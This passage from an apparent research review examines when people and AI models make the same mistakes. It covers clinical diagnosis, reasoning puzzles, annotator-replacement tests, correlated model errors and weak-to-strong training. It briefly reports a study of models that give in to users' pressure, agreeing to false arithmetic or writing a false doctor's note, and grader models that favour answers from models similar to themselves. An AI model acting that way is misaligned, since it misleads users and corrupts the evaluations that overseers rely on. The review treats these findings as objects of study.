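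After the trial, the team compared the model's answers with the physicians' initial diagnoses in 58 sampled cases, 29 from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. It also included all the physician's recommended next steps in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first.

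The 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate* explains that the lower figures come from comparing the model's answers with those of physicians in the other group. They therefore show how often the model would agree with a physician whose answers it had never seen. The model had been instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's, but this evidently didn't keep the two separate. The preprint's analysis was exploratory and small, though a difference between 14 cases and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

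Repeating a physician's diagnoses isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of them will be correct. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the physician is wrong in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models, most at several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in all. Each version answered once with the case alone and once after seeing a simulated physician's list that left out the correct diagnosis.

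The misleading list reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. Because the simulated physician was always wrong, this drop is an increase in shared errors caused entirely by the order of the answers. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the next steps that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

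Newer models can therefore be much more resistant to a physician's opinion, but a hospital can't assume that any particular model is. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the physician was uncertain restored much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested. Asking the model for its answer before showing it the physician's opinion is simpler and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

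Physicians can also adopt a model's mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which incorrect recommendations from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training about AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one.

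In the orthopedic study, by contrast, no physician changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after seeing the model's answers. But the model was wrong on only four cases, and most physicians had already misdiagnosed those, so the study was a poor test of whether wrong answers would mislead physicians who had been right.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a way to keep human and AI judgments separate. A person and an AI system each answer alone, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers simulated this method on ten existing datasets, four of them medical, including skin cancer diagnosis by dermatologists. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It required a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

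Most of the benefit came from cases where the AI was right. When the first person wrongly disagreed with the AI, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who made the same mistake and then saw the AI's advice accepted the correction only 34% of the time.

When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47% of the time. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so they could not have copied it. They were more likely to be wrong on cases where the AI was wrong, as one would expect if people and AI find some of the same cases hard. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, their answers agree and the case isn't sent to a second person, so the mistake goes undetected even though the judgments were kept separate.

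## Experiments on why people and models share some mistakes

The studies so far count the items that people and models both get wrong, but a count can't explain why they share those mistakes. Experiments get closer to the causes by changing something, such as one word in an item or how long a model reasons, and checking how the mistakes change.

### Changing a single word

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes about everyday events. Each of the 433 items had a blank and two options to fill it. In one item, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the labeler chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models did well on this item. When the soup was on the table instead, both often still chose "warmer", although the stove can't heat it there.

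In a second set of items, the researchers swapped words that should make no difference. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, was more sensitive to such swaps than people, and its results correlated with theirs at 0.40 across these items.

The main set covers 11 categories, such as compass directions to a distant city, each split into items whose answer is an outcome and items whose answer is a cause. Across these 22 groups, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma-4-12B favored the right answers. Humans and the model both did worse on compass directions than on directions such as "in front of", and worse when an action left an object unchanged than when it had an effect.

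The match was much weaker for individual items within a group. Across the 42 models whose internal scores the researchers could read, human accuracy was only about 3 percentage points higher when a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger. Some of this weakness is noise, because only about 18 people answered each item. In 15 of the 22 groups, Gemma-4-12B matched individual people's answers about as well as people matched one another.

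On other items, people and models made different mistakes. In one, a bowling ball weighs down the right side of a seesaw and Ali puts a tennis ball on the left. About 88% of people correctly answered that the left side stays up, but the older Gemma-3-27B chose "goes down". In another, Ali moves a book from under a table. The same model answered correctly, but 38% of people answered that the table moves too.

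Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. In a second group of participants, the odds of answering a repeated item wrong were about 3.8 times as high if the first answer had been wrong.

Some of the errors may be reasonable readings, though. When a story mentions Ali turning on the stove, readers could reasonably infer that Ali is about to heat the stew, so "warmer" is a sensible guess. This could also explain why coffee gave a different result, since people less often heat coffee on a stove. At least one answer in the key also looks wrong. For a painting that starts on Ali's left and moves left, the key has "right", but 70% of people chose "left".

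### The pattern-matching explanation

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both compare the whole scene with familiar ones instead of applying a general rule. Such a comparison depends on whether the pot holds coffee or stew, while a rule about stoves would work equally well for both.

They tested this idea inside the models by studying attention heads, the components that carry information between words. For each item, they wrote three variants that changed the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that kept it, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. They then copied one head's activity from a variant into the model's processing of the original item. They classed the head as sensitive to structure if the model's answer shifted more with the variants that changed the right answer, and as sensitive to content if it shifted more with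 those that kept it.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models.

This is good evidence that the models' resemblance to people depends on the heads that respond to content. But switching off those heads also lowered accuracy more than the other interventions, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage to the model. The researchers couldn't run the same experiment on people, so the evidence for the explanation in people is only behavioral.

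Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the items correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, compared with 71% for people. The two models also resembled people less than some weaker models did.

### The same kind of error on different puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied errors on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solvers draw the answer themselves, so a wrong grid can suggest which rule they used.

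The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at high, medium and low reasoning effort. To find the rule behind an error, the researchers followed three steps:

1. Start with a short program that solves the puzzle.
2. Have a language model propose changes to a few lines of it.
3. Run each altered program and keep those that reproduce the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

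After the researchers removed near misses and copied grids, this method reproduced 49% of the human errors and 51% to 63% of each model's errors. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to color the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched the output of a program that colors the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

LeGris and colleagues call this "attribute misselection", or relying on the wrong feature. It was the most common type of error for both people and models. It accounted for 45% of the reproduced human errors and, on a smaller set of shared puzzles, 43% to 64% of each model's. People and models also left out steps or applied the wrong transformation. In both groups, the mistaken rules tended to be simpler than the correct ones, even after the researchers corrected for their method's tendency to shorten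 programs.

The method may exaggerate how similar people's and models' error categories are. Changing one line of a program often swaps one feature for another, so the search could favor attribute misselection whether a person or a model made the error. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to propose and sort the programs may have influenced the categories. In a test on errors with known categories, the full procedure assigned the correct category at most 76% of the time.

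The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the altered programs. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers would identify the model's error about two times in three (an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance). One clue was added arithmetic, which appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of model errors, depending on the model. For the two model settings that were more accurate than people, the classifiers did not reliably beat chance. But they had far fewer errors from those settings to learn from, so those errors are not necessarily more humanlike.

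People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. The correlation between two separate groups of people would show how much of that gap is noise.

Two labelers can make the same kind of error without making it on the same item. Suppose two bookkeepers record the same invoices, and both sometimes read a handwritten 1 as a 7. If one does this on invoice 12 and the other on invoice 40, comparing their books would reveal both errors, but the comparison would reveal nothing if both misread invoice 12. Two labelers can also make different kinds of error on the same item, as when two people fail the same puzzle by following different wrong rules. Finding similar categories of error in people and models therefore doesn't show that one would miss the other's mistakes.

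### Whether the order of examples matters

Some wrong rules, such as the one that colors the rightmost shape, fit only some of the examples. LeGris and colleagues checked whether these rules fit the first or the last examples on the screen. The table covers the errors that the method could reproduce across the 400 puzzles.

| Solver | Accuracy | Errors whose rule fits only some examples | Of these, fits the first | Of these, fits the last |
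| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 59.9% | 22.1% | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 33.6% | 28.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 19.6% | 40.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 14.7% | 37.6% | 26.2% |

People's partial rules fit the first examples more than twice as often as the last. GPT-OSS-120B's partial rules also fit the first examples more often at every effort level, while Qwen3.5-27B's fit the first and last almost equally often. The paper's main comparison uses only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting made at least one error that the method could reproduce. On those puzzles, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort resembled people, so the conclusion depends on which puzzles one includes.

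LeGris and colleagues suggest that people may settle on a rule after checking only the first few examples. They also raise the possibility that puzzle designers put the simplest examples first, so a crude rule would fit the early ones no matter who used it. The GPT-OSS results are compatible with both explanations. Shuffling the examples for each solver would distinguish them, because a tendency to fit the early examples would persist after shuffling only if it came from the solver.

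### A comparison from vision

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model-human kappa with human-human kappa by testing 20 models and 153 people on 960 questions about images. The highest kappa between a model and the human majority was about 0.4. Kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63 when people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, but 0.37 when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. The human benchmark therefore depends heavily on how people do the task.

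Viewing time also affected which models people resembled. Models that process the image and the question separately shared the most errors with people who had only glimpsed the image, roughly as their low accuracy would predict. Most models that process the two together were closer to people who had looked at the image for longer. For 9 of these 14 models, accuracy and the general difficulty of the items did not fully explain the resemblance.

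Athreya and Malladi used their silhouette test to examine whether more accurate models make less human-like mistakes. Accuracy and kappa had a positive correlation of 0.38 across all 45 models, although the paper's title, *More Accurate, Less Human*, suggests a trade-off. Among the 34 models more accurate than people, the correlation was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 78% of the silhouettes and had a kappa of 0.59 with people, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognized 81% and had a kappa of 0.33.

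*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of heavily distorted photographs, found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers, but kappa between models and people still ranged from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older models. Higher accuracy evidently doesn't make a model's errors more like people's, though the silhouette results suggest that it doesn't necessarily reduce the resemblance either.

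### Inherited mistakes or hard items

Models might share people's mistakes because they learned them from human text and judgments, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. Alternatively, some items may be hard for any labeler because they give too little information or require too many steps. None of these experiments varied the training text, so they test the two explanations only indirectly.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the coffee and stew items, because both require the same reasoning. But they aren't clear evidence of inherited mistakes either. A model could learn from accurate recipes that stew gets hot when someone turns on a stove, and a person could learn it by cooking. Both might then apply this knowledge to a stew on the table, and the model would share the human error without having learned it from anyone's mistake.

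Studdiford and Lupyan ruled out one simple form of inheritance, in which models just repeat common phrases. The match between models and people barely changed after the researchers accounted for how common each item's word sequences were and how predictable its text was, as measured by the older model GPT-2.

Changing a model's reasoning effort provides some evidence that difficulty explains shared mistakes, since the training stays the same. When LeGris and colleagues lowered GPT-OSS-120B's effort from high to low, its accuracy fell from 72% to 25% and its incorrect rules became simpler. Training text can't explain that change, but limited effort can, and it may also explain why people oversimplify. However, lowering the effort didn't concentrate the model's mistakes on the puzzles that people miss, as the correlation with people's success rates stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 at every effort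 level.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning on the everyday items that people more often got wrong, even compared with other items in the same category. Those items seem to require more work from the model too, although it usually got them right.

Difficulty depends on the labeler. Kang and colleagues found that strong models correctly answered some questions that most people missed even with unlimited time. About 76% of these questions came from three benchmarks that made up 30% of the items. Many involved small details in large images, which people may have been unable to make out on a fixed-size display. A model that receives the image at higher resolution doesn't have that problem. Difficulty can explain shared mistakes only when the same feature of an item causes trouble for both people and models.

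The silhouette study is the best evidence that models can share human errors without learning from human text. DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions or labels, had a kappa of 0.44 with people. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, had 0.45, and three other models trained with captions had between 0.22 and 0.37. The test had only 80 silhouettes, and the researchers used labeled examples to turn DINOv2's output into answers. The task was also to recognize shapes, so the results reveal little about mistakes of fact or judgment, which a model would be more likely to pick up from text.

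For vision and abstract puzzles, the better supported explanation is that the same items are hard for both people and models, though this accounts for only part of the pattern. For everyday reasoning, shared expectations about the world seem at least as plausible an explanation as mistakes that models inherited from people. Matching wrong answers can't show which explanation is right, because people and models can choose the same tempting exam option for separate reasons.

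A more direct test would train two copies of a model on nearly identical text. For one copy, researchers would replace passages that contain a particular human mistake with passages on the same topic that neither repeat nor correct it. They would then test both copies on items where people tend to make that mistake and on other items that people find equally hard. If the model learns the mistake from its training text, the copy trained on the altered text should make fewer errors than the other copy on the first group and about as many on the second. If the model makes the mistake only because the items are hard, both copies should do about equally badly on both groups.

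The errors would also remain if shared expectations caused them, so researchers would then need a second test. They could keep the mistaken passages and remove accurate ones, such as descriptions of people heating stew on a stove. If the model then stopped expecting the stew on the table to get warmer, it must have learned the error from correct text.

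## Replacing one annotator or a whole panel with models

Many annotation projects have no reference labels, so researchers can't count anyone's mistakes. Instead, they decide whether a model can replace an annotator by measuring how well it agrees with several people. Two tests published in 2025 turn this measurement into a yes-or-no decision.

### Leaving out one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, consider a replacement justified if the model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as the group's own members do. At least three people label the same sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too. For tasks with fixed categories, the test then has four steps:

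1. Set one person's labels aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Count how often the model's score is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's count, as a share of all items, is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance called epsilon. The allowance reflects how much cheaper model labels are.
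4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12 of 100 items, the person agrees better on 15, and they tie on 73. The model then does at least as well as the person on 85% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%. With an epsilon of 0.1, the result is too uncertain for the model to win. With an epsilon of 0.2, the model wins even though the person did slightly better. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.

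Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. In the first version of the paper, they also varied epsilon for four of the models. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing epsilon and why the researchers chose it.

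Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the people's majority label gets a perfect score. Such a model would repeat all of the majority's mistakes. Suppose two of three people give an item the same wrong label and the third labels it correctly. A model that repeats the mistake ties with the two people who made it and beats the third, while a model that gives the correct label only ties with all three.

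### Checking whether the group's agreement changes

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, put a model into a group of people and check whether the group's overall agreement changes. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

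Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The procedure is as follows:

1. Have two separate groups of people label the same items, and calculate alpha for each group.
2. Replace one person in the first group with the model and recalculate alpha. Do this for each person in turn and average the results.
3. Repeat the calculation on many random samples of the items to see how much the figures vary.
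4. Test whether the average change in alpha lies within a margin in both directions. The margin is a fraction, such as half, of the difference between the two human groups.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on two tasks. On movie ratings, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed. On the truthfulness of political statements, alpha was 0.098 without the model and 0.100 with it, but the model failed because the results varied too much for such a small margin. The margin was also uncertain, averaging 0.034 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.030.

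The political statements had 43 human annotators, so replacing one of them can hardly change alpha, whatever labels the replacement gives. He et al. show that the effect of a swap shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. When they used random labels in place of the model's, alpha fell only to 0.090. The random labels also failed, but they came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did (p = 0.092 against 0.155).

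*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer test that avoids some of these problems. The team includes all three researchers who proposed the alternative annotator test. For each item, they draw a few human labels at random, usually three, and replace one with the model's. By default, the model passes if the test rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. Unlike in the equivalence test, a model can't fail by raising agreement. In their simulations, a model that labeled at random passed only when alpha among the people was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Neither of the tasks He and colleagues used would qualify.

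There is some evidence that this kind of test favors accurate models. Omar and colleagues ran their test on 20 datasets, and with the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. On one image dataset that also had reference labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

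### Passing with different mistakes

A model can pass these tests whether or not it makes mistakes on the same items as people. Suppose three people label 100 items with two equally common labels, and each person gets a different 10 items wrong. Model A gets 10 items wrong that all three people get right. Model B gets the same 10 items wrong as Person 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
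| Errors shared with Person 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Kappa with Person 1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| Alternative annotator test, epsilon 0.1 | Passes | Passes |
| Average alpha after a swap (0.60 before) | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Both models beat all three people on the alternative annotator test, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. The equivalence test could even favor Model A, whose errors are less like those of the human annotators. Model A leaves alpha unchanged because its mistakes are as scattered as those of the person it replaces. Model B raises alpha by repeating Person 1's mistakes, and that increase could make it fail the equivalence test.

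The tests also can't detect mistakes that people and models share. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test that relies on human labels. Researchers could have counted shared errors on the political statements, which came with experts' verdicts, but the equivalence test doesn't use those verdicts.

These tests are still useful for their intended purpose, which is to check whether a model's labels fit in with those of the available annotators. About 100 items are enough for that. Checking whether a person would catch the model's mistakes requires reference labels and a count of the four outcomes.

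### The same model labels, two verdicts

A model's result can also change even when its labels stay the same. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) studied how 60 language models respond when a user pushes them to do something they shouldn't, such as agreeing that 5 × 9 is 54 or writing a false doctor's note. Parikh wrote 17 codes for how a model holds its position or gives in, such as warning the user or acknowledging their feelings. Six models applied the codes to every conversation, and Parikh and two student assistants separately applied them to 50.

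The six models agreed with one another more (alpha of 0.66) than the three people did (0.46). Four of the six models passed the alternative annotator test with an epsilon of 0.1, each beating all three people.

Parikh then reviewed the items on which people and models disagreed and revised all three sets of human labels using one set of written rules. Alpha among the people rose to 0.79. Against the revised labels, none of the six models passed on its own, but their majority vote still beat two of the three people, which is enough to pass.

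The models failed because the people agreed much better with one another after the revision, which made each person harder to beat. The revision hadn't moved the human labels away from the models' labels. Parikh accepted 113 additional codes during the review, and at least three of the six models had already proposed 112 of them.

The original passes were therefore partly due to inconsistent human labels. For example, Parikh had probably overlooked some warnings. After Parikh's labels were revised, kappa between Parikh and one of the students on that code rose from 0.26 to 0.80, although the student had never seen the models' labels. Calderon and colleagues expect disagreement among people to make passing harder, because it makes each comparison noisier. But it also lowers the score a model has to beat, and that effect seems to have been stronger in this study.

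The revised labels aren't a fully reliable reference either. Parikh calls their match with the models partly circular, because the models' labels determined which cases were reviewed. As in the recheck of the TRUE datasets, any errors that people and models shared would have gone uncorrected. To count these shared errors, another expert would have to label the 50 conversations without seeing anyone else's labels.

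### When every annotator is a model

If a model passes the alternative annotator test, that supports using it to replace one annotator while the others stay. If a project replaces the whole panel with models, it also matters how often the models make the same mistakes.

Language models often give the same wrong answers as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports results for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the difference from chance.

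Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. On the second set, coming from the same company raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by about 8. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors even after the researchers accounted for these factors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

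Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models in the same band from other developers. On two sets of difficult questions, CAPA similarity rose with accuracy. Unless question difficulty explains most of this trend, people who choose the most accurate models for a panel will also tend to choose models that fail on the same questions.

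Shared errors also distort grading when one model checks another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

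The cost to a panel is easy to calculate for numerical ratings. If n labelers are equally noisy and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, then:

variance of the average = (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r) × variance of one labeler

The table applies this to a panel of five. The last column shows the result when the five vote on items with two possible labels and each is right 80% of the time. In this calculation, all five give the same answer on a share r of the items and answer independently on the rest.

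| Correlation between errors | Variance left after averaging | Accuracy of the majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 86% |

Five labelers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5. At 0.6, averaging even 100 labelers would leave about 60% of a single labeler's error variance. The formula covers only random error, so if all the models rate too generously by the same amount, averaging won't reduce that bias.

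A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between each model and the people. By the same formula, adding a second labeler leaves 80% of the variance if the correlation is 0.60, and about 70% if it is 0.41. In the diagnosis study by Zöller and colleagues, a second model was likewise more likely than a physician to repeat a model's wrong diagnosis. Replacing one member of a human panel with a model may therefore do little harm, or even help, but replacing the remaining people too could remove much of the benefit of having a panel.

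### Where models do better than people

For some purposes, a single model can be better than a small group of people. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or nonbinary people would find an online comment toxic. For each of the 120 comments, at least 50 members of the group had said whether they found it toxic themselves, and their average answer served as the reference. For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own votes. Models also estimated a group's view more accurately than individual members of that group did.

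A few yes-or-no votes are a very noisy measure of a group's opinion. If 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four votes will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. A model can do as well as those four votes without being very accurate, as long as its estimates aren't consistently far too high or far too low.

This advantage shrinks as researchers collect more votes. A larger sample of women gets closer to what women think, while asking the same model again changes little because its answers hardly vary. Amin and colleagues reduced the error modestly by combining large models from different developers, but the combination was often still worse than the best single model.

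The model tested on finer groups was also less accurate for more specific or less common groups. People were better than most models at telling which comments men and nonbinary people would judge differently.

These findings are compatible with the evidence on shared errors because the task is different. When the goal is to estimate a group's opinion, that opinion is the right answer by definition. But a whole group can be wrong about whether a medical claim is true, and a model that predicts the group's opinion perfectly will then be wrong too.

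Liu and Hou (2026), in *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, argue for panels of small models on a task with correct answers. They had 12 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters label the biomedical abstracts that crowdworkers and GPT-4 had labeled in the 2023 data collection described earlier. The crowd labeled 46.4% of segments correctly, the best small model 81.6% and GPT-4 83.6%. The best ways of combining labels reached 84.0%. Liu and Hou conclude that groups of small models consistently outperform individual human annotators, at a small fraction of GPT-4's cost.

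The small models clearly beat the unscreened crowd, but the evidence for combining them is weaker. The crowd's 46.4% is a low baseline, because the best crowd method in the original study reached 81.5%. Liu and Hou describe the combined results as using crowd labels along with the models', so the 84.0% can't be attributed to the models alone. A simple majority vote reached only 78.1%, below the best small model on its own. In a second dataset of 12,277 segments from newer papers, GPT-4's labels served as the reference, so a small model that repeated one of GPT-4's mistakes was scored as correct.

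If more accurate models share more errors, small, less accurate models may still benefit more than large ones from being combined in a panel. Liu and Hou report that their 12 models' labels were not strongly correlated. However, they compared labels rather than errors, and some of the models were right on fewer than 60% of segments, which would lower their agreement anyway. The study of small models making numerical estimates found strongly correlated errors, so small models don't necessarily make different mistakes.

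### Adding noise to imitate people

Amin and colleagues found that models vary less than people, which is a problem for anyone who wants simulated annotators to behave like real ones. One early solution was to add noise. In 2023, Stanford researchers built AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback for training chatbots. They used several prompted models as annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the resulting preferences to imitate the variability of human labels.

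Randomly flipping labels can make simulated annotators disagree as often as people do, but the flips affect easy and hard items alike, so the items a model gets wrong become less similar to those a person gets wrong. Suppose a person and a model each get 20 of 100 two-label items wrong and share 12 of those errors, when chance would produce 4. The kappa between their errors is 0.50. Flipping a quarter of the model's labels at random would raise its errors to about 35, with about 11 shared with the person, when chance would produce 7. Kappa would fall to about 0.20.

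## What a supervisor's mistakes do to the model trained on them

Labels often serve as training data for another model, and a mistake then does its harm through what the student learns from it. The stand-in assumption, that a small model can take the place of a human supervisor in weak-to-strong experiments, rests on three premises:

1. What a student learns from weak labels depends on the labels and the student, whoever produced the labels.
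2. Small models' labels resemble people's in the ways that affect the student.
3. Today's students respond to weak labels much as future, more capable models will respond to people's.

The first premise is hard to dispute when the student receives only items and labels, but some experiments use more than that. In their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained students on the small model's probabilities for each answer, whereas people usually give a single label. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, whether each of its labels is right, and keep only the labels with the highest scores. With this filter, the 13-billion-parameter student that had barely improved on unfiltered labels came within 0.3 points of the accuracy it reached with reference labels. Researchers can't read a human annotator's internal activity this way, so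 to use the method with people they would need another way to tell which labels to trust, such as agreement between annotators.

### Equal accuracy, different students

The other two premises depend on which features of the labels affect the student. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran experiments showing that the labels' accuracy alone doesn't determine their effect.

In the simplest one, they took a language model's internal representation of science questions, which is a long list of numbers for each question, and trained simple classifiers on it. The supervisor could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, mistakes included. The results depended on the kind of error:

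- **Errors the student could reproduce.** With the supervisor's own labels, the student did hardly any better than the supervisor.
- **Random errors.** The researchers took correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture.** They added random flips to a supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips.

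Random label flips follow no pattern, so with enough data they largely cancel out. A mixture of random and systematic errors is probably the most like human labels, which contain both careless slips and misunderstandings. If a model can easily learn the misunderstandings, training it on a tired annotator's labels might make it as good as the annotator would be when rested, but no better.

Burns and colleagues also trained whole language models on several altered sets of labels for each dataset. Each set had the same error rate as a small model's labels, but the errors were on different items. They were placed on random items, the longest or shortest items, or the items that a strong model was least sure of or most confidently right about. The students' PGR varied widely. When the errors were on the longest items, students began copying them early in training. When the errors were random,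 students often kept improving throughout. With a small model's real errors, students typically improved for a while and then started to copy them.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt, which gave the weak label and asked the student for its own answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They also tried their most successful method for language tasks, the confidence loss, which rewards a student for confident answers even when those answers contradict the weak labels. Its PGR was normally about 0.8 but averaged only 0.046 in this test, although the method still helped on several tasks.

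This is a worst case, since nobody would include the supervisor's answer with every question in practice. But it shows that a method that succeeds with a small model's labels won't necessarily succeed with every other weak supervisor, because the confidence loss worked very well until the labels became easy to copy.

Students smaller than the model that labeled their data can also learn its systematic errors. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that small text classifiers trained on a language model's labels were less accurate than those trained on reference labels, varied more between training runs, and stopped improving sooner. Filtering out uncertain labels and combining several classifiers helped only partly. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) similarly warns that a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels will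 not correct GPT-4's biases. These students may have been less able than a strong student to avoid learning the errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about weak supervisors.

### Whether students will copy people more easily

In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point, as judged by reference labels, would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points. Training past that point apparently taught the students their supervisors' errors.

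Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, but they suspect that future models will imitate human errors more easily. Training such a model on human labels could teach it to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. If so, experiments with small models make the problem look easier than it will be.

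In the exam studies, models were usually only moderately good at predicting human mistakes, but they had only prompts to work from. A student model trained on thousands of one annotator's labels would have a much better chance of learning that annotator's habits.

One way to avoid human mistakes would be to train only on items that people find easy. Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from people's attempts to solve them. They trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles, with the cutoff for "easy" set between 800 and 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as without training, or slightly worse. Leaving out the items people get wrong therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to solve them.

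### Supervisors and students with different mistakes

Whether the supervisor fails on the same items as the student may also affect the result. Goel and colleagues tested this with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. Before training, they used CAPA, their version of kappa that also uses probabilities, to measure how similar each supervisor's answers were to the student's.

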